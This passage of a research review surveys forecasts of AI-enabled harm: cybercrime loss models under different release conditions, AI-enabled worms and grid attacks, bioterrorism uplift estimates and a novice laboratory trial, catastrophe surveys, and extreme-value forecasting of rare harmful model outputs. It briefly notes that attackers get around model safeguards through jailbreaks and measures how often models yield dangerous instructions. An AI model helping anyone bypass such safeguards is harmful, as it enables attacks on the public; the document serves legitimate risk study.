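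The researchers trace part of the decline to the LLM estimators' narrower and more symmetric ranges, which lowered the means. The means of all four factors fell in the espionage model, and a 10% fall in each would reduce the expected loss by about a third.

AI may hinder some expert attackers, but the narrowing is a flaw in the procedure. It also lowered individual factors in the models of data theft, password theft and service overload, where increases in other factors offset the reduction. The estimated uplift in those three is probably too low as well.

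SaferAI's researchers call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures without further validation, but they think the models can already help set priorities. That may be optimistic, since ranking the nine scenarios by uplift would put ransomware against large companies near the bottom, partly because of how an LLM set its ranges. The nine losses also don't add up to a world total, because the scenarios are narrow and one attack can lead to another, as when a password thief sells access to a ransomware group.

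The best AI models are now far beyond the late-2025 level, and may be far beyond the saturated level too. By July 2026, the best score on Cybench was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Anyone using the nine models today would have to choose the saturated setting for the variables that depend on Cybench, so those variables would have the same values for Claude Mythos Preview as for GPT-6.2 Astra.

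### Mythos Preview under five release conditions

Anterola and colleagues wanted to put companies' different thresholds on one scale. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, even though its Mythos Preview had done better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the easier of AISI's two cyber ranges, which it completed in six of ten runs, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues therefore estimated the yearly harm that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add under different release conditions.

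The forecast starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides that sum among ten types of attack and then estimates how many extra attempts AI would cause. For example, the baseline for phishing is 80 million attempts a year with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, or $80 billion. With public access to the AI model, attackers make another 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, adding $19.2 billion in losses. The added losses across all ten types total $67.9 billion.

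For other release conditions, they multiply the harm from each type of attack by an exposure factor, which is the AI-enabled harm under those conditions divided by the AI-enabled harm under ordinary public access through the company's servers.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
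| Public access with strong safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The comparison point is $1 billion, which comes from California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Losses stay below it only under the last two conditions. To keep losses below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

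The law's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, whereas these figures are yearly totals, mostly from small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number only as a rough reference. The mismatch still makes the threshold very easy to exceed, because $1 billion is 0.2% of the baseline. A tool that made the world's cybercriminals 1% more productive would add five times that amount, and nobody could confirm the increase from loss data that are uncertain by a factor of ten.

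The estimate also depends little on the capability indicator. A model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion a year, one at the level of GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion, and one that completed six runs in ten would add $67.9 billion. The total rises by only about a third across this range because nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes that the simulation doesn't test. Release conditions matter far more, changing the estimate by a factor of more than 400 between open weights and vetted customers.

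Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors, success rates and number of extra attempts themselves, and say that all of these values need to be replaced with measurements. If the exposure factors for vetted customers were a little more than three times too low, losses under that condition would also exceed $1 billion. The conclusion about public access is more robust, because it holds even if the baseline is only $100 billion.

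Another choice that lowers the estimate is to count only the extra attempts and leave existing ones unchanged. If AI also raised the success rate of existing attempts to the same level, for every attack type where the current rate is lower, the total would be about $164 billion.

Some of the baseline rows are hard to believe. One critical infrastructure row has 60 attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $3 billion of damage per successful attack, which implies six such disasters a year. Another row implies slightly more than one $10 billion attack a year. Anterola and colleagues explain that they chose the rows to add up to $500 billion, so the total can be reasonable even though some rows are not. The implausible rows contribute almost nothing to the AI estimate.

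The paper also gives two numbers for the chance that a skilled group breaks into a large company and takes control of its network. Multiplying the stage probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware model gives 8.4%, while Mythos Preview's record on The Last Ones gives 60%. The harm estimate uses the higher number. The gap probably arises because the first number is about extortion of real companies and the second is about a weakly defended simulation, though Anterola and colleagues treat it as an open question. Using 8.4% would cut the estimated added harm under public access from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

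Their proposed threshold does not rely on any of these dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones at all, using at most 100 million tokens per run. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. However, one lucky run would still be enough, because the lower end of the type of interval they specify (Clopper-Pearson) is above zero after a single success in any number of runs.

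### Computer worms

When a type of cyberattack does most of its damage in one rare event, an average number of attacks per year is less useful. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, instead estimate the chance that at least one such attack happens. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, and they consider worms that destroy, encrypt or corrupt data. They put the damage from the two best-known cases, both in 2017, at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

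Both worms used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Others built the tools into worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti infer that the hard part is developing an "elite exploit", code that can take control of widely used software remotely without any action by the victim. The other steps are much easier, so an AI that could develop such an exploit would remove the main obstacle.

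The capability in their forecast is correspondingly specific. They suppose that a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states, they estimate the probability p that the class has the capability and that at least one member is willing to use it. Then

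expected damage from the first attack = (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)) × damage

If each of the five classes of attacker had a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 22.6%. Adding the five chances would give 25%, which overcounts years in which more than one class attacks. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage would be $2.26 billion a year. The calculation includes only the first attack because that attack would change what follows, by inspiring imitators or by frightening companies into better security.

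In this model, the AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year. A survey that asked directly about total risk gave similar results. The median cybersecurity expert put the chance of a worm attack in 2026 that causes at least $10 billion in damage at 41% with the capability, about 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 15%, three times the baseline. Those increases of about 29 and 10 percentage points imply at least $2.9 billion and $1 billion in added damage a year.

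The two methods are not independent checks on each other, because many of the estimates came from the same small pool of people. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom had read a briefing by Halstead and Righetti. The respondents also disagreed about which attackers the added risk would come from. Two forecasters who agree on the total would want different safeguards if one expects it to come from lone hackers and the other from states.

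The historical record gives some support to the baseline. Two worms of this kind caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, which implies about a 13% chance per year and an expected loss of around $1 billion a year. But with only two events, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

Before Mythos Preview existed, the median expert expected the capability to arrive in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative and say it is hard to rule out that an unrestricted model at the level of Mythos Preview would already have it.

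### Blackouts

An attack on the power grid has no comparable single obstacle. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers a $100 billion loss, which would require cutting power to around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. The attackers would need to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, so they would still be far from success with a model that had passed one difficult technical test.

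The leading cyber states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but outside a war the threat of retaliation gives them strong reasons not to. It is unclear how making such an attack easier for them would affect risk. An AI that enabled much less skilled groups to carry one out would probably create greater dangers elsewhere first. GovAI therefore considers $100 billion attacks a poor trigger for costly safeguards and suggests that $10 billion attacks, which look qualitatively easier, may be more useful for setting thresholds.

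### Access, defence and organisation

The headline figures of these forecasts are not comparable because Anterola and colleagues cover cybercrime in general, while the worm model covers only the first occurrence of one kind of attack in a year. More of the difference comes from what each model assumes about access, defence and how attackers work.

| Model | Access to the AI | Defenders' use of AI | Attackers |
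|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's nine scenarios | Full access for every attacker | Left out | More attackers and attempts mean proportionally more harm |
| Ten types of cybercrime | Depends on the release condition | Set to zero, then varied as a check | AI adds 2% to 20% more attempts |
| Worms | Open weights without safeguards | Discussed, but not in the equation | One capable and willing attacker is enough |

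SaferAI's researchers assume attackers have full access because determined ones could get around the safeguards of even the leading models in 2025. They suggest multiplying the risk estimate by a probability of access once safeguards improve. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about two alternatives to unrestricted open weights. One was to keep the model on the company's servers with safeguards, and the other was to give defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondent expected both to reduce risk, but estimates of how much varied widely. Some respondents thought safeguards would stop mainly the less skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume the same pattern, with a vetting system that lets through 90 times as much of the risk from leading states as from amateurs. Nobody has measured that ratio, although access affects their result more than any other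 variable.

All three models leave defenders' use of AI out of their main equation. SaferAI's researchers justify this by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues set defenders' use to zero, then test how much this assumption affects their estimate. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, the total under public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

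Halstead and Righetti expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. AI helps attackers write exploits and helps software companies write fixes, but it does less to speed up the installation of those fixes. Halstead and Righetti think it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of common software to install a fix, and that the danger is greatest during this period. They expect new software that its makers have checked with AI to start replacing older software after six to twelve months.

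A yearly figure can hide a short rise in risk followed by a longer fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major worm is normally 1% a month, or 11% a year. A new AI model raises it to 4% a month for three months, after which better defences bring it down to 0.5%. The chance for the first year rises to 15%, although nine of the twelve months are safer than before. In the second year it falls to 6%. A forecasting model that left out defence would keep the monthly chance at 4% and predict a 39% chance for each year.

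The forecasts differ most in how they treat the way an attack is organised. In SaferAI's equation, doubling the number of attackers doubles the damage, which suits fraud and ransomware. For worms, the number of attackers matters only until one of them succeeds. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professional hackers, so giving all of them the ability to release a worm is dangerous even if very few are willing to do it. They say in retrospect that they should have made the number of attackers a separate variable. For a blackout, the number of groups matters less than whether any one of them can run a large operation.

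Under all these assumptions, people organise the attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that AI working at machine speed could make the number of attempts depend on the AI's capability instead of the number of criminals, in which case adding 2% to 20% to today's attempts would be far too little. AI agents could also weaken the constraint GovAI identifies for the power grid if they became good at coordinating work across many targets. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures that ability directly.

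## Forecasting biological misuse and catastrophe conditional on capability

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so models of biological misuse can't start from rough yearly counts of attacks and losses, as models of cyberattacks can. Some researchers therefore skip most of the causal graph and ask forecasters how likely a disaster would be if AI had a specified capability. The answer is a conditional forecast, P(disaster | capability). Forecasters still have to think about attackers and defences, but the forecast leaves those intermediate variables implicit.

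### Asking experts for the risk directly

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had a worrying capability.

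| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Two safeguards together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The first would require companies to keep their leading models on their own servers and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's rules. The second would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

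The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is an overall forecast, so it already includes whatever help the experts expected from AI. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the virology test can't consistently put the chance of a pass above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The experts did think an early pass unlikely, and most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030.

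By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the best virologists. Experts in an earlier survey had estimated that such a result would raise their overall forecast of outbreak risk to around 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the 1.5% forecast assumed rapid AI progress in every area, and that most of this progress had not happened when the test result arrived five years early.

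### GovAI's calculation

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, also starts from a hypothetical capability but writes down the steps in between. The scenario is narrower. One person, or a very small group, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Six factors give the yearly toll:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × success outside the laboratory × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

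The capability has two parts. In a randomised trial, AI must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a live virus within three months. In a second trial, it must help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. Righetti estimates the first four factors for three groups of people. In the table, an arrow marks a value that changes once AI has the capability, and the last row is the product of the four above it.

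| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attackers per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

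Adding up the last row gives 0.0081 capable attackers a year without the AI capability, or about one every 120 years, and 0.0568 with it, or one every 18 years. Righetti puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at 20%, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. His Monte Carlo simulation gives almost the same result, a rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%).

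In this model, an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, an estimate based on natural pandemics. The report estimates 2,000 deaths a year without the capability and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion. These figures are medians of the simulated values, although the report calls them expected deaths. The distribution is so skewed that the mean is probably about four times as high. Righetti also considers AI that helps find more dangerous viruses, which raises the annual risk to 1.3% and the median to 52,000 deaths a year.

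Most of the inputs come from reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest a rate. For success outside the laboratory, 45% of the attempts in a database of terrorist efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded, but the rate was only 21% for individuals seeking biological weapons. Attempts to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War give a lower bound, with 2 of 32 injuring the target. Elaborate heists give an upper bound, since 18 of 23 worked. Righetti also raises the rate for people who can manage the laboratory work, since they are unusually capable.

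Willingness is the hardest factor to estimate. Past plots with unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year, and assassination attempts suggest about 0.1. A calculation from the number of people with extreme beliefs gives a rate as low as 0.00002. In a survey of experts and superforecasters, estimates for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, though Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. The chosen value of 0.03 lies between the estimates from past plots and assassination attempts, but the record does not rule out a rate ten times higher or lower. If the rates for all three groups are wrong by the same factor, the estimated annual risk is wrong by that factor too.

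In the table, biology PhDs make up three quarters of the capable attackers without the AI capability but only a fifth with it, because there are many more graduates for AI to help. The trial in Righetti's definition would measure only the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. That change alone would raise the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.47%, less than a third of the total increase. The rest comes from assuming that AI would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that easier attacks would lead twice as many non-experts to try. These assumptions are reasonable, but a regulator who saw the trial result would still be relying mostly on judgement.

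Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Seeing Righetti's estimates first probably pulled their answers towards those numbers, but individual answers still varied so much that some pairs of 90% intervals didn't overlap. The typical interval spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people who could carry out an attack, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

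### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, measured something close to the laboratory success rate in Righetti's model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

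The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could miss a fairly large effect. It was designed for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates that occurred, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. A statistical model pooling all five tasks estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis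 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the evidence as a whole best supports a modest benefit.

The trial does count against a large effect. The 95% interval for the difference in the main outcome is roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the 10-point rise Righetti uses to define the capability, at least for these models and tasks. If AI multiplied the success of both non-expert groups in his model by 1.32, the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. At 2.35, the top of the multiplier's interval, the risk would reach 0.22%.

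The models available to participants included o3, which had matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test a few months earlier. The experts in the first study had treated that test score as about as alarming as AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus, but the models in the trial came nowhere near enabling that. Participants often couldn't get accurate answers from the models on the task that most needed specialised knowledge, and people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

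#### Newer models and more skilled people

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. AI models have had well over a year to improve since the trial, novices have had more practice with them, and software that connects models to laboratory tools might help further. The trial's 39 four-hour sessions also amounted to only about a month of full-time work. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of those willing to spend a month on an attack would persist for a year, yet the survey behind his laboratory estimates implies that this 8% would account for 63% of successes among graduates. The trial was too short to show whether AI helps such people. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so its success rates are too high as estimates for the real world.

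The trial did not include biology PhDs, so it provides even less evidence about skilled attackers. AI may help experts more than novices, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs contribute the most to today's risk. Doubling their laboratory success and changing nothing else would raise the modelled annual risk to 0.28%, which is higher than the model's result for the top of the trial's range for novices.

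#### What forecasters did with the result

The 77 people in the institute's later survey forecast these results before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Forecasters had earlier predicted the virology test result at least five years too late, but here they greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

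Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute then asked what they would forecast if a repeat of the trial in 2026 had a different outcome. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

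A fivefold rise in success slightly more than doubles the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, a fivefold rise for both non-expert groups doubles it. This agreement is encouraging, although Righetti is also an author of the trial and drew on one of the institute's surveys for his estimates. Trial results are more useful conditions for a forecast than benchmark scores, because the trial measures something much closer to the harm. Respondents expected the AI group's success rate to be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

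### Forecasts of global catastrophe

The same approach can cover every route from AI to disaster at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This wave ran in May and June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years because of AI. The experts answered for two scenarios for 2030, one where AI is a capable assistant to human workers and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

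In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting a similar question to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AIRO runs every week, and each model does its own web research before giving probabilities and a short rationale.

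| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

When the experts assume rapid progress, their forecast is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. For the two later dates, the AI models' forecasts without any assumption are higher than the experts' forecasts under rapid progress. The models' forecasts also differ from each other. For 2050, Opus 5 gives 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gives 7.5%.

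AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and then forecasts the risk if the actual score is higher or lower. In September, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. If the score reached the level that each model gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%. This increase is much smaller than LEAP's because the condition is much milder.

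These forecasts can't be checked against outcomes the way weather forecasts can. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that benchmark uses questions with known answers, and the skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event 25 years away. The four models come from only two companies and search the same web, where they can read LEAP's results. Weekly changes in the forecasts are probably more informative than their level, since a sudden change at least shows that new evidence moved several models' forecasts.

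The LEAP survey's forecasts of cybercrime losses will be easier to check. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expects the 2031 figure to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasts already differ for 2026, at $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

A third survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, seems far more alarming. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five.

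Much of the difference comes from the definition. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about a hundredth of 1% of the world's population, and a loss of $100 billion need not kill anyone. But the definition can't explain the whole difference. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. Yet LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at no more than 25% by 2031 and 62% by 2050. Either the 18 risks overlap heavily, or people give higher numbers when asked about each risk separately, or the assumption that nobody acts makes a very large difference.

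The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to using such numbers at all, partly on grounds of legitimacy. It argues that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's probability doesn't contain one. This objection is strong against the bare percentages from LEAP and AIRO, but weaker against Righetti's model, because a critic can replace its willingness estimate and recalculate.

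### Why early arrival looks worse than it is

Worlds in which a capability arrives early differ from others in many ways, and forecasters rightly take those differences into account in their conditional forecasts. These forecasts therefore don't isolate the effect of the condition. If the risk is three times as high when the capability arrives early, delaying it would not necessarily cut the risk by two thirds.

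Suppose there is a 30% chance that companies and countries are racing to build AI and neglecting safeguards. If they are, a dangerous capability has a 70% chance of arriving early. If they are not, the chance is 20%. Early arrival multiplies the annual risk by 1.5 in either case.

| Annual risk | Capability arrives early | Capability arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Racing world | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Calm world | 0.3% | 0.2% |
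| Forecast, given the arrival date | 0.84% | 0.28% |
| Risk if something else fixes the date | 0.57% | 0.38% |

A forecaster who knows all this will correctly give a probability of harm of 0.84% for early arrival and 0.28% for late arrival, a ratio of three. This ratio overstates the effect of early arrival because racing is a confounder, a common cause of early arrival and harm. Racing worlds make up 60% of the cases with early arrival but only 14% of those with late arrival, and they are dangerous in both. The last row applies the do-operator, which keeps the share of racing worlds at 30% and gives the true ratio of 1.5.

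An insurer who learns that the capability has arrived early should use 0.84%, because the news is also evidence of a race. A government that could delay the capability by a year without affecting anything else should instead compare 0.57% with 0.38%.

AIRO's factor of 1.42 mostly reflects what a high benchmark score in March 2027 would indicate, which is that progress is fast and will stay fast. The score itself can hardly cause much of the risk up to 2030. The factor is therefore likely to mislead if it is used to show how capabilities and policies shape the risk, which is what the institute hopes such forecasts will help to do. The institute is more careful about LEAP, saying only that the scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The first biorisk study's estimate for safeguards has the same problem as AIRO's factor. A country that requires DNA sellers to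 screen orders may also be more careful in other ways, or it may be reacting to a recent scare. If the experts allowed for this, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% isn't purely the effect of the two safeguards.

A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute shows how easily people can mistake a conditional forecast for a causal effect. Participants gave a median chance of 90% to AI agents that improve their own software if no rule stopped language models from calling themselves through software, and 67% if such a rule existed. The organisers concluded that promoting the rule could have a high impact. But participants gave the rule only a 7% chance of existing by 2027, so the 67% forecast describes an unusual world. They also forecast that an AI disaster would raise the chance of another policy, US limits on computing power for training, from 10% to 30%.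 If disasters lead to rules, a good rule can look useless because it tends to be adopted where risk is already high. A useless rule can also look good if the governments that adopt it are cautious in other ways that reduce risk. The two forecasts alone don't show which bias is larger.

The distinction would matter greatly if conditional forecasts had legal force. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that regulators give AI forecasters access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes, and use their forecasts to trigger regulation. One of these forecasts is the probability of a biological disaster given deployment. A company that releases only the models it believes are safe will get a low number, since deployment is evidence of safety. But the regulator needs to know the risk if it allows the release of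 this particular model. Access to the company's notes would help, because the forecasters could see most of the reasons for the decision and would learn little more from the decision itself.

Forecasters without such access can still estimate the effect more accurately with better questions. One option is to specify an arbitrary cause for the capability arriving early, such as a lucky technical shortcut that brings it forward by a year while everything else stays as expected. Another is to ask about the confounder as well. In the example above, separate forecasts for racing and calm worlds would recover the ratio of 1.5. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) had experts build simplified Bayesian networks out of forecasting questions, which is a natural format for this. However, each confounder has to be identified first and adds more forecasts, so the forecasters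 end up drawing much of the causal graph that the direct question was supposed to avoid.

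## From test results to failures and incidents in use

A model can pass every safety test and still fail thousands of times in use. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per query, 1,000 tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a billion queries will produce it about 1,000 times. At 95% confidence, 1,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean three million failures in a billion queries.

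To predict incidents from test results, a forecaster has to estimate how often the model will fail in use, how much harm a failure will cause, and how much of that harm will be recorded.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that a response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when a test produces no failures, these estimates show that some queries came closer to causing one than others.

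Much of the risk comes from the worst queries, and a larger set of queries will include worse ones. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability shows roughly what to expect from a one-in-1,000 query, and the tenth highest shows roughly what to expect from a one-in-100 query. A company that expects a million queries needs to know about the one-in-a-million query, which its sample almost certainly doesn't contain.

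Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

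If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm should fall in a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in rarity has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the Gumbel pattern, the line means that every further tenfold increase reduces the exponent by a third of its remaining size.

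| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of failure for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few test queries with the highest probabilities. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 79 instead of 1 in 15.

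The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one response. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For example, it is 39% for 500,000 queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests per substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders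 of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Anthropic's own summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts of 90,000 requests from 900.

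Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any responses. Real instructions can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and searched them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But 500 responses are too few to measure a probability much below 1 in 500, which limited how large the errors could be.

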